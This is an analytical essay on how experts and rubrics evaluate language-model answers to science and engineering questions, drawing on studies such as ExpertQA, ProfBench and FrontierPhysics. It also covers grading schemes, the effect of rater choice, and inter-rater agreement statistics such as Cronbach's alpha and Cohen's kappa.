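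With four options, guessing gives 25% on average. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the share they know is (score − 0.25) / 0.75. That comes to 12% for the skilled outsiders and 53% for the experts. The gap is partly by design, since the writers wanted questions that outsiders could not look up. Still, it shows that intelligence and a search engine can be poor substitutes for training in the field. Outsiders who cannot find an answer in half an hour are also unlikely to judge reliably whether a chatbot has found it.

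As of September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top model score of 95.45% on the hardest 198 questions, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated". The outsiders' results are therefore useful today mainly as evidence about human raters.

Specialists can struggle in their own fields too if the task is laborious. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited people with PhD-level expertise and asked each for six research questions in areas where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI systems wrote a long report on each question. The specialists then chose the three reports they felt most confident about and checked 40 claims in each. On test claims with known verdicts, they were right only 60.8% of the time, even though their full payment depended on passing hidden tests. The researchers chose important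 and risky claims, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary ones. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an expert's verdict as the truth merely because the claim is in their field.

Practising engineers are largely missing from this evidence, as they were from the Delft study. A professor may give a design method full marks for being correct, while an engineer who has to build the design may notice that it needs a part nobody sells.

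### Thirteen freelancers in seven fields

Xu and colleagues required much less expertise than most university studies do. They hired 13 freelancers through the website Upwork, all with at least a bachelor's degree in the field and some experience of working in it, such as teaching or summarising scientific articles. Each question took 15 to 30 minutes and paid $3.25, which works out to between $6.50 and $13 an hour. The 260 judgements cost $845 in total.

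Even these modestly qualified experts paid more attention to accuracy and completeness than crowdworkers did. But the most common deciding factor was how easy an answer was to follow, and it was equally common in both groups.

The questions came from Reddit, an online forum where people ask others to explain things in simple terms. Xu and colleagues used questions posted after the model's training data ended, so that it could not have memorised the replies. The experts compared popular human answers either with less popular ones or with answers from a version of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They preferred the model's answers to human ones 61.8% of the time, but the results varied greatly by field:

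| Field | Experts | Preferred the model's answer | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | – |
| Technology and computing | 1 | 60% | – |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 0.65 |

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Three fields have no kappa value because each had only one rater. In law, for example, the 90% means that one freelancer preferred the model in nine of ten comparisons, and another lawyer might have preferred it in five.

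The overall figure of 61.8% is the average of the seven percentages, so the one lawyer counts as much as the three historians together. The numbers of experts and questions imply 145 judgements comparing human and model answers, of which 78 favoured the model. If each judgement counts equally, the preference falls to about 54%. The claim that experts slightly preferred the model therefore depends on whether fields or judgements are weighted equally, and neither choice is wrong.

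Xu and colleagues do not regard disagreement between experts as a failure by one of them. Two biologists may agree that one answer is more complete and the other easier to follow, but value these qualities differently. The researchers conclude that a single overall score is not meaningful and recommend judging such qualities separately.

### Twelve specialists in one field

Guo and colleagues instead recruited twelve leading physicists for a single subject, high-temperature superconductors. The panel wrote the 67 questions to cover its members' differing views of what matters in the field. Nine of the members graded the answers blind. The researchers kept a score only if the same expert had graded all the systems on that question and criterion, so that a strict grader could not put one system at a disadvantage.

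Four of the six systems, ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini, could search the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the researchers built, worked from a collection of 1,726 experimental papers. NotebookLM scored significantly higher than the other five on balance, comprehensiveness and supporting evidence. Its result on succinctness is less clear. The paper reports a marginal advantage, but Venugopalan and Kim (2026), who also co-wrote the paper, describe it as the least succinct of the six in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*.

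The researchers conclude that a curated collection of papers improves answers, but the results for their own system only partly support this. It did significantly better than all four web-based systems on evidence, only two of them on balance, and none on comprehensiveness. Instructions may also partly explain NotebookLM's success. The researchers told it to summarise the major points of view, which would naturally help its score for balance, and to assume a reader with a PhD in physics. They describe no such instructions for the web-based systems. Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes NotebookLM, although the graders did not know which answers were NotebookLM's.

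The experts' comments are more informative than the ranking. The experts found that systems missed relevant papers that did not use the question's wording, cited early results that later work had overturned, and presented speculation as consensus. In one answer, NotebookLM cited neutron scattering as evidence about the symmetry of the paired electrons. Neutron scattering does not measure this, and none of the answer's references mentioned the technique. A physicist from another field could easily have accepted the sentence, because it mentions a real method and sounds like the rest of the literature.

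The systems were also poor at using figures. One question was about the size of vortices, small whirlpools of current in a superconductor. The panel wanted a particular published image that shows a surprisingly wide halo around each vortex, about 100 ångströms (10 billionths of a metre) across. Neither of the two systems that could supply images found it.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation "is not up to date". Before they finished the manuscript, panel members had noticed that newer models handled text better but still could not retrieve the right data plots. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but other specialists could still use the questions to test current systems.

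### When a different panel gives a different result

One way to try to improve a panel is to choose more confident experts. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, asked eight materials scientists from three institutions to grade 20 recipes that language models had written for making materials. Grading each recipe took about 23 minutes. The researchers then compared the full panel with the three members from the group that had reported the highest confidence.

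They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters' scores distinguish better recipes from worse ones in the same way. A value near or below zero means the raters show no consistent pattern.

| Criterion | All eight | Three most confident |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable materials | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Suitable equipment | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Suitable methods for testing the product | 0.78 | 0.45 |
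| Feasible in a laboratory | −0.58 | 0.70 |
| Overall score | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The full panel had no consistent view on feasibility, while the three most confident raters agreed fairly well. Kim and colleagues suggest that large panels suit straightforward criteria and small, confident ones suit complex criteria. But according to an appendix, the three most confident raters were all master's students, and the group with the lowest confidence included the panel's only two PhD candidates. The confident three also came from one institution, so they may have agreed because they had learned the same laboratory habits. If so, their agreement is weak evidence of whether a recipe would work. The less confident raters may simply have recognised that some recipes were outside their specialty.

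The choice of raters also changed which language model a laboratory would pick to stand in for human graders. The researchers compared each model's overall scores with the experts'. An August version of GPT-4o matched the three confident experts best, with a correlation of 0.80, against 0.63 for a November version. When compared with the whole panel, the November version had the higher correlation, 0.75 against 0.61. With only 20 recipes, these differences could be partly chance.

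### When the experts belong to rival schools

Raising the standard of expertise does not help when the best specialists disagree about the subject. Physicists still disagree about what makes electrons pair up in high-temperature superconductors. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort highly cited papers by the explanations they support. They distinguished nine candidate mechanisms and found 5,446 papers that gave some support to at least one.

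Suppose a chatbot attributes the pairing to magnetic fluctuations and argues the case well. Physicists who favour this explanation give the answer a 5 for correctness, and those who favour a rival give it a 2. A panel of eight supporters and four opponents gives an average of 4, or "mostly correct" on the Delft scale. With four supporters and eight opponents, the average falls to 3, solely because the panel's composition has changed.

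Matching the panel to the balance of opinion in the literature would not solve the problem, because, as Cheng and colleagues warn, a mechanism with fewer supporting papers is not necessarily wrong. Physicists from other fields would have less at stake, but they would be more likely to miss errors such as the one about neutron scattering.

Guo and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by grading answers for balance, which meant presenting several views where the field disagrees. This standard is sensible for a student who wants an overview, but it would penalise a chatbot for committing to one mechanism, even if experiments later proved that mechanism right.

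Specialists can judge narrower points about an answer even though their ratings cannot settle whether the disputed explanation is correct. Supporters of a mechanism can judge well whether an answer states their case accurately, and opponents are more likely to notice when it leaves out evidence against the mechanism. Both sides can check whether a cited experiment found what the answer claims. Readers learn more if researchers publish these judgements separately, with each rater's position in the dispute, than if they publish only an average. This was not possible for the open research questions in the Delft study, because each answer had only one rater, who may well have belonged to one side of the dispute.

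## How grading schemes turn an answer into a score

Researchers can ask experts to score an answer as a whole on general criteria, judge each statement in it separately, or check it against a list of points written for that question. The choice affects which mistakes lower the score and how long grading takes.

### General criteria for the whole answer

The Delft participants scored every answer on the same nine criteria. Four of the researchers designed the rubric, based on published lists of the skills that scientists and engineers need and on grading schemes that universities use for students. Schulze Balhorn and colleagues wanted each criterion to apply to ChatGPT and to measure only one aspect of an answer, and they wanted the nine together to cover everything important. They described what each score meant, using every score from 1 to 5 for eight of the criteria and only 1, 3 and 5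 for the format of an answer.

A form like this takes little work. The researchers wrote it once and used it for 594 answers in dozens of fields, without needing a reference answer for any of them. Each participant made at most 27 judgements, nine for each of three answers. The form can also capture problems that no single sentence contains, such as an answer that drifts off topic or leaves out half of what was asked. But it does not record where a mistake is, and a rater's general impression can influence every score (the halo effect). The scores also depend heavily on the wording of the anchors, and several of the Delft anchors combine qualities that do not always occur together.

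Critical attitude is the clearest case. Each of its anchors describes both how far the answer questions itself and how reliable it is:

| Score | Does the answer question its own results? | Are the results reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardly or never | Doubtful |
| 2 | Some of them | Always need checking |
| 3 | Can evaluate them | Generally |
| 4 | Yes, and it questions the literature or specialists too | Generally |
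| 5 | Yes, critically, and it can evaluate the literature or specialists | Yes |

Suppose ChatGPT gives the correct boiling point of a solvent and expresses no doubt. The answer would score 1 under the middle column and 5 under the right-hand one. If ChatGPT instead gives a wrong value and warns that it may be wrong, the answer would score high under the middle column and low under the right-hand one. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the low average for this criterion means that the answers rarely expressed doubt or that the raters found them unreliable.

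For reasoning, a 4 means that ChatGPT can "independently draw conclusions" from established knowledge. A 5 also requires the conclusions to be correct and to rest on "state of the art" knowledge. An answer that reasons confidently to a false conclusion therefore fits a 4. A perfect answer to a Bachelor question may not strictly qualify for a 5, because the question requires only textbook knowledge. An incorrect conclusion can also lower the scores for both reasoning and scientific correctness, although the researchers wanted each criterion to measure only one aspect. The word "independently" doesn't help raters distinguish between answers, because ChatGPT produced all of them without help.

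The completeness scale combines completeness and detail into one score. An answer that scores 1 or 2 is incomplete and lacks detail, a 3 is complete but not detailed enough, and a 4 or 5 is complete with most or all of the details. If a question asks for both the sag of a beam and the highest stress in it, an answer that works out the sag in detail but ignores the stress fits none of these scores. The average for Master questions, 2.93, is close to the score for a complete answer without enough detail, but a mix of incomplete and thorough answers could produce the same average.

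To score the impact of an answer, raters have to predict what would happen if someone used it. That depends on who uses it and whether a colleague checks the result first, and the form specifies neither. The anchors also mix how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. A 1 means that using the answer "would" lead to severe consequences, and a 2 means that it "could" lead to harmful ones. If bad advice creates a small chance that a dam will fail, raters could reasonably choose either score, because the consequences are severe but unlikely.

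Researchers can find such problems before a study begins by having several raters score the same sample answers and explain their scores. Splitting a criterion in two would solve most of these problems but would make the form longer.

### What "not applicable" does to an average

The average score for critical attitude can change considerably depending on when raters think the criterion applies. Suppose five participants ask about disputed topics and each give the answer a 3, while another five ask for a physical constant. If the second five mark the criterion "not applicable", the average is 3. If they each give a 1, the average for the same ten answers is 2.

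In the Delft study, about half of the scores for critical attitude are missing. The published average of 2.11 would have been about 1.56 if every missing score had been a 1, and about 3.56 if every missing score had been a 5. Neither substitution is justified, since a criterion that does not apply has no right score, but the two-point range gives an idea of how much the average depends on when raters decided that the criterion did not apply.

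The "not applicable" option also makes it harder to compare criteria. The average for level of English covers nearly all 594 answers, while the average for critical attitude covers only the half or so that raters chose to score. Scores would be more consistent if raters had a written rule for when to choose "not applicable", such as whenever a question asks for a single established fact. Reporting the number of scores beside each average would also help readers.

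### Judging one claim at a time

A score for a whole answer can hide a false sentence among true ones, so Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertQA*, had experts judge answers sentence by sentence. The experts had formal training and at least three years' work experience in their field. Each wrote five questions that had come up at work or that they were curious about, and at least two of the five had to describe a hypothetical situation. One engineering question was how licensing a small modular reactor would differ from licensing a large nuclear plant.

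The researchers collected 2,177 questions in 32 fields. Of the 524 experts who wrote questions, 92% went on to judge answers, which is presumably why the paper's abstract gives the number of participants as 484. Six systems supplied the answers, with one answer per question. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4 on its own, four that combined GPT-4 with a search for sources, and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

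A program split each answer into sentences, 5.8 on average, and the researchers treated every sentence as one claim. The expert who had written the question first judged whether the whole answer was useful. For each claim, the expert then judged five things:

- whether it was relevant to the question
- whether every word of it was factually correct
- whether it needed a citation
- whether the cited source supported it
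- whether that source was reliable

That comes to about 30 judgements per answer, compared with nine on the Delft form. The experts then rewrote the claims to make them correct. Malaviya and colleagues considered splitting sentences into smaller claims but decided this would cost considerably more. To check the labels, they themselves judged answers to 120 of the engineering and medicine questions, and agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time on most properties.

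The systems are long out of date, but the results still show how much it matters whether experts judge whole answers or individual claims. Experts marked about 87 to 89% of GPT-4's answers as useful, compared with 73 to 80% for Bing Chat and the systems that searched for sources before answering. But they labelled just over half of all the claims "definitely correct".

These results are compatible, partly because "definitely correct" was the highest of five labels. In many fields, experts gave more than 85% of claims either that label or the next one, "probably correct". Malaviya and colleagues suggest that experts may have held back from the top label because it is hard to be certain about a fact in a short time. A low share of "definitely correct" claims therefore does not necessarily mean a high share of errors. An answer can also be useful despite a doubtful sentence, for instance if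 it names the right method and the expert knows enough to ignore a questionable remark about the method's history.

Even so, some of the doubtful claims must have been in answers that experts marked useful, so a useful rating did not mean that every claim was definitely correct. Suppose that 45% of claims fell short of "definitely correct" and that all answers were about equally long. At most 27% of the answers were not marked useful. Even if every claim in those answers fell short, they would account for only 27 of the 45 percentage points. The other 18 points would have to come from the useful answers, where about a quarter of the claims would then have fallen short.

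Judging an answer claim by claim is a good way to find mistakes, including ones that raters of whole answers easily overlook. For example, when GPT-4 worked without search, it cited plausible websites, such as NASA's for astronomy, but a rater had to open the links to notice that the pages usually had nothing to do with the claims.

Marking each sentence as true or false is a poor way to detect omissions, such as a missing warning, because graders mark only what the answer says. It can also miss faulty reasoning, since a conclusion may not follow from the true sentences before it. Unless researchers add weights, a wrong date in an aside counts as much as a wrong load in a calculation.

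### Lists written for one question

Experts can deal with omissions and weights by deciding in advance what a good answer to a particular question must contain. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 specialists wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. For each task, the specialist wrote about 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria and used them to grade responses from three models. This produced 7,347 judgements, each of one response on one criterion, or about 31 criteria per task.

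Each criterion has a weight w, from 1 for an optional extra to 4 for something critical. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

score = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. A response that meets one critical criterion and two minor ones (weight 2) but misses a major one (weight 3) scores 8/11, or 73%.

In one chemistry task, a chemist adds sodium hydroxide to a mixture of acetic and formic acid, and a grader can check two of the criteria in seconds. One requires the volume of sodium hydroxide that brings the mixture to a pH of 7.0 (0.11938 ± 0.001 litres). The other requires the pH once both acids are neutralised (9.05 ± 0.05).

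A mistaken response can still meet a precise criterion. Neutralising both acids takes 0.120 litres, which is within the first criterion's tolerance. A response that confuses neutralisation with a pH of 7, as students often do, would therefore get credit for the volume and lose it only for the pH.

Such lists take a lot of expert time. The ProfBench specialists spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including the grading, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. At that rate, the 594 Delft questions would have taken roughly 6,000 to 12,000 hours, although many were much simpler than a ProfBench task. Most of this work comes before the first answer. Once a list exists, graders can apply it to every new model, and researchers often have an LLM judge do this.

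### Negative points, pass marks and blockers

If a list of criteria only awards points, a response loses nothing for a false or irrelevant statement that no criterion mentions. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in 1,100 law and finance tasks by weighting criteria from −10 to +10. A response earns 8 to 10 points for an essential element, loses 1 to 3 for an irrelevant tangent, and loses 8 to 10 for an error that makes it invalid or harmful. One criterion subtracts points if the response discusses a section of the US tax code unrelated to the question. The researchers also told experts not to penalise the same mistake twice.

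Negative points can discourage answers that mention everything in case some of it is on the list. In ProfBench, which has no negative weights, this strategy seems to have gained little. When the researchers changed GPT-5's setting from brief to wordy, its responses became almost twice as long, but its score rose only from 62.2% to 66.3%.

Designers of a grading scheme must also decide whether strong parts of an answer can make up for weak ones. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives each research question a 10-point rubric and counts 7 points as a pass. One question concerns waves in a magnetised plasma, a gas of charged particles. Its rubric gives 1.5 points for the condition under which the waves become unstable, so a response that gets only this condition wrong scores 8.5 and passes.

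You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, allow no such compensation for essential points. Their benchmark, published in November 2026, has 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. An AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself) has up to ten hours to do the research, compute results and write a paper. A program checks the numbers. A second agent then applies a rubric with two kinds of criteria. Blockers are requirements that a paper must meet to be scientifically valid. The remaining criteria receive a score s of 0, 1 or 2 and a weight w from 1 to 10. If the numbers are right and the paper meets every blocker, the score is

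S = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ)

and otherwise it is 0.

For example, one task is to find the point at which a chain of atoms changes from a disordered to an ordered state. An agent fails a blocker if it misunderstands the type of transition. The other criteria include constructing the mathematical model (weight 8), extrapolating to large systems (8), synthesizing information (5) and using literature (2). If these were the only four and a paper scored 2, 2, 1 and 0 on them, S would be 100 × 37/46, or about 80. The same paper would get 0 if it failed a blocker.

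The three benchmarks produce very different headline figures:

| Benchmark | What the percentage means | Highest result | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | Weighted share of criteria met | 65.9% (GPT-5) | 2025 |
| FrontierScience-Research | Share of responses with at least 7 of 10 points | 25% (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) | 2026 |
| FrontierPhysics | Share of attempts with correct numbers and no failed blocker | 27.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2026 |

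Only the last row includes recent models. The percentages would not be comparable even if the tasks were equally difficult, because they depend on how researchers convert points into percentages. A model that earned 6 of 10 points on every question would score 60% if researchers reported its average points, and 0% if they reported the share of answers that earned at least 7 points.

The FrontierPhysics results also show what the rubric adds to the numerical checks. Claude Opus 5.5 got all the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts, but only 27.4% also met every blocker, so about two in five of the numerically correct attempts failed on scientific grounds. The weighted criteria made much less difference. The model's average score was 26.0 with failures counted as 0, so the attempts that passed averaged about 95 out of 100.

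### When a good answer is not on the list

A fixed rubric can penalise a correct answer that its author did not foresee. In one FrontierScience question, chemists ask how a mild base and an oxidant turn one polymer into another. The rubric gives one point for proposing that the base and the oxidant first form a particular kind of complex, and another for describing how this complex attacks the polymer. A response that argued well for a different mechanism would miss both points, even if later experiments supported it. The LLM judge could not award them anyway, because its instructions are to treat the rubric as the gold standard even if the rubric seems wrong.

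Requiring graders to follow the list makes scores more consistent, because graders who are allowed to overrule it will do so according to their own knowledge and taste. Researchers who want to keep graders to the list therefore have to make the list fairer.

Researchers can start checking a grading scheme by having other specialists review it. Every FrontierScience research question went through at least two independent reviews, and the researchers discarded any question the writer and a reviewer could not agree on. In PRBench, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but the tasks have almost 18 criteria each, so about one per task is still disputed.

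Reviewers may also overlook the same alternatives as the author, so it helps to look at real answers that failed. The FrontierPhysics researchers had task authors examine all 168 attempts by one configuration of GPT-6 Astra, and other physicists then checked their reports. They concluded that nine attempts had been wrongly marked as failures, eight because of flaws in the task or its grading scheme and one because the reviewing agent made a mistake after software that converted the paper to text dropped a minus sign.

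Correcting nine grading errors among 168 attempts raised the number of passes from 25 to 34, so the original grading had failed about a quarter of the attempts that deserved to pass. Wrongful failures matter most when success is rare, as on any benchmark hard enough to challenge current models. You and colleagues corrected the faulty tasks and repeated or regraded the affected attempts.

They also graded the task authors' own papers and manuscripts, which were available for 33 tasks. These scored 96.2% on average, though three failed a blocker. The high average provides limited reassurance, because authors naturally write rubrics that fit their own papers. Grading a correct solution by another physicist who used a different method would be a better test.

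Sometimes the method is part of the question. In a task on moiré materials (stacked atomic layers whose patterns do not quite line up), GPT-6 Astra passed every numerical test, mostly by using a special symmetry argument. Two of its three attempts still failed because the task had asked for a general procedure that would also work without that symmetry. This seems fair because the requirement was in the instructions, but it would have been unfair if the requirement had appeared only in the rubric.

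### The beam answer under all three schemes

In the beam example from the first section, the chatbot used a factor of 8 instead of 3 in the formula and got a deflection of 3 millimetres instead of 8.

Under the Delft rubric, the answer gets a 5 for question relatedness, a 5 for completeness, and a 4 or a 2 for scientific correctness, depending on the rater. It probably gets a 4 for reasoning, since it draws a conclusion without difficulty, but the wrong one. The average for scientific skills is then 4.5 or 4.0, so either rater would report a good answer.

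An expert who works claim by claim might judge it like this:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The beam is a cantilever. | Correct |
| The standard formula assumes a straight, uniform beam and small deflections. | Correct |
| The deflection is FL³/(8EI). | Incorrect |
| With the given values, the free end sinks 3 millimetres. | Incorrect |
| If that is too much, use a deeper section. | Correct |

Three of the five claims are correct, so the answer scores 60%. The expert has located the error, but it counts twice because the false formula leads to a false result. A more lenient expert could accept the result, the fourth claim, because the arithmetic is right, which would raise the score to 80%.

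For a question-specific rubric, an engineer might divide ten points as follows and add one penalty:

| Criterion | Points available | Points given |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the beam as a cantilever | 1 | 1 |
| States the assumptions | 1 | 1 |
| Uses FL³/(3EI) | 3 | 0 |
| Substitutes the values correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 8 millimetres, within 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Recommends a change that would increase the sag | −3 | 0 |

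The answer scores 3 out of 10 and fails by a wide margin. If the engineer had made the result a blocker, the answer would score 0. This verdict is the most useful of the three for someone who has to decide whether the beam is safe.

But the same list would be unfair to another response. Suppose a chatbot recognises the cantilever, divides the beam into a thousand short pieces, adds up their bending numerically and reports 8.00 millimetres. It never writes the formula or states the assumptions, so it gets 6 points and fails a pass mark of 7 despite having the right answer. If the engineer changes the third criterion to "uses a method that is valid for a load at the tip", the response gets 9. The grader then needs to know enough mechanics to recognise a valid method, which the original list did not require.

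## Whether raters agree

Under the Delft rubric, one engineer could give the beam answer a 4 for scientific correctness and another a 2. To find out how often this happens, researchers need at least two people to score the same answer. The Delft study had only one rater per answer, and its reliability figures measure only how well each rater's own scores fit together.

### Consistency within one rater's scores

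Internal consistency is how far one rater's scores on several criteria move together. Inter-rater agreement is how far different raters give the same answer the same score. The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σ sᵢ² / s²)

Here k is the number of criteria, sᵢ² is the variance of the scores on criterion i (roughly, their average squared distance from the mean), and s² is the variance of the total score. If the criteria are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the criterion variances, and alpha is 0. If answers that score high on one criterion also tend to score high on the others, the totals spread out more and alpha approaches 1.

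Schulze Balhorn and colleagues calculated alpha for each group of criteria at each educational level and considered a group consistent if alpha was above 0.7, a common threshold.

| Group | Criteria | Bachelor | Master | Open research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic skills | 2 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Scientific skills | 4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Skills beyond scientific knowledge | 3 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

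The low values for basic skills are unsurprising, because an answer can score high on one skill and low on another. For example, if a participant asks for code and ChatGPT describes the algorithm in excellent English, the answer scores high for language and low for format.

Alpha also rises with the number of criteria, which puts a group of two at a disadvantage. When the criteria vary about equally, alpha depends only on k and the average correlation r between criteria:

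α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for r gives about 0.2 to 0.3 for the basic skills, 0.5 to 0.7 for the scientific skills, and 0.7 to 0.8 for the remaining group. The groups therefore differ even after allowing for their size.

The researchers conclude that the criteria within each of the two consistent groups "consistently measure the same underlying skill". However, raters can produce a high alpha without agreeing about anything. Suppose two raters score the same answer on the four scientific criteria:

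| | Relatedness | Completeness | Correctness | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Rater B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The variance is 4.5 on each criterion, which sums to 18 across the four criteria, and the variance of the totals is 72. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 18/72) = 1, the highest possible value, even though the raters differ by three points on every criterion.

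Rater A may be severe and give low scores to most answers. Or A may have disliked something about this particular answer, perhaps a wrong factor in a formula, and marked it down for completeness and relatedness as well. This halo effect would look the same in the table. Both habits make a rater's scores move together, which raises alpha. If half the variation in each criterion came from differences in severity and the other half was unrelated from one criterion to the next, r would be 0.5 and alpha for four criteria would be 0.8. That is almost the Delft value for Bachelor questions, even though the criteria would be correlated only because the same person scored them.

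A high alpha does not prove that this happened, because the criteria may really be related. An answer that misunderstands the question, for example, will often be both incomplete and incorrect. If two raters, A and B, scored each answer, researchers could correlate A's completeness scores with B's correctness scores. If this correlation is as strong as the one between A's own scores for the two criteria, the relationship comes from the answers. If it is much weaker, a good part of the relationship comes from the raters.

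Even with suitable data, halo effects are hard to measure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade student essays, initially suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained humans. A comparison on the same scoring scheme found no credible excess halo in the models, and the researchers left the question open. Severity was easier to measure. The most lenient and most severe of twelve models were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale of ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On another set of essays, the models' severity differed by 15 to 33% of the score range, while two trained human graders differed by about 1%. Delft participants received a rubric, but the Delft paper describes no practice round for aligning their standards.

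None of this can be checked in the Delft data. At each educational level, every answer had a different rater, so a low score could reflect a poor answer or a severe rater, and no reanalysis can estimate how far the raters would have agreed.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same score. It can be high even if neither rater reads the answers, because two raters who accept nearly every answer will usually agree.

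Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

To find pₑ, researchers multiply the two raters' rates of using each category and add up the products. Kappa is negative if the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to three or more ratings per answer, which may come from different people for different answers. In Fleiss' kappa, pₒ is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and pₑ depends on how often the raters as a group use each category.

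Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing ratings, and researchers can choose how much each disagreement counts. With squared distances on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. The basic forms of kappa treat both as equally serious, which makes them a poor choice for a scale like Delft's.

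### Why the same agreement can give a different kappa

Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 86. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.22. If each had accepted 50 and they had still agreed on 86, kappa would have been 0.72.

| | Each rater accepts 90 | Each rater accepts 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 83 | 43 |
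| Both reject | 3 | 43 |
| Only one accepts | 14 | 14 |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.72 |

Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. The low kappa is still informative, although some of them treat it as an artefact. When each rater accepts 90 of the 100 answers, 17 answers are rejected by at least one rater and only 3 by both. The raters agree about most answers but hardly at all about which ones are bad. This matters a great deal if experts are meant to catch dangerous advice, and much less if the aim is only to learn how often a second opinion would change a verdict.

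Other coefficients are less sensitive to prevalence. One of them, PABAK, is 2pₒ − 1 for two categories and would be 0.72 in both columns. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) report another, Gwet's AC1, in *ENGTRACE* for this reason. Their benchmark uses 150 templates, short programs that generate engineering problems with worked solutions. Three experts in each branch of engineering decided whether to approve that branch's templates. Fleiss' kappa was 0.589 and AC1 was 0.914, and the researchers attribute the gap to the experts approving nearly everything.

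The researchers hid four faulty templates among the real ones in each branch, and every expert rejected all four. In this case, that is better evidence than either coefficient. The experts could evidently recognise a bad template, at least when someone had planted the fault. A study of chatbots could easily include a few deliberately wrong answers too.

### From numerical answers to research reports

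Gull and colleagues also had fifteen experts, three per branch, label 300 responses from five models to 60 engineering problems. The experts agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was right, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97. Agreement was lower on whether a response reached the necessary intermediate quantities (0.88) and on the individual steps (0.78). In a later round, experts adjudicated 255 steps they had disagreed on, without seeing who had given each label. If the published kappas include the results of that round, they overstate how well the experts agreed at first.

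Each expert also labelled seven responses a second time, and kappa between the two passes was 0.83. Since experts did not fully reproduce their own labels, some of the disagreement between them is probably inconsistency rather than a difference of opinion.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on fill-in-the-gap medical exam questions, usually answered with a single word such as "insulin". Ten physicians saw a reference answer and marked each response correct or incorrect. All ten graded the answers to the same 200 questions. On average, the 45 pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.61.

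Physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the kappa excludes these cases. The typical abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Physicians agreed far less about whether a question was easy, medium or hard (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21).

The prevalence problem appears in these data too. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of verdicts about Gemma 3 4B, a small model that got only about one question in seven right, and on 82.9% of verdicts about the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was slightly lower for the small model (0.62) than for the larger one (0.66).

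*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) concerns a more open task, in which experts judged research papers rather than chatbot answers. Seven specialists from one South African university appraised 24 papers on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. Three of them read each paper and answered fourteen multiple-choice questions, such as whether the sample was large enough. The researchers report that the experts reached consensus on 310 of 336 items (92%), but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34.

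These figures look contradictory because "consensus" meant that at least two of the three experts had chosen the same option, which often happens by chance. Twelve of the questions had four options, one had three and one had two. Three people choosing at random would all pick different options 37.5% of the time with four options, 22% of the time with three, and never with two, so they would reach consensus on about 66% of the items. The figure would be higher if one option were much more popular than the rest.

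The researchers thought alpha was too sensitive to single responses and used their own measures instead. Alpha alone does understate agreement, since all three experts gave the same answer to more than half of the items. But 92% overstates it, and the share of unanimous items would have been a better headline figure.

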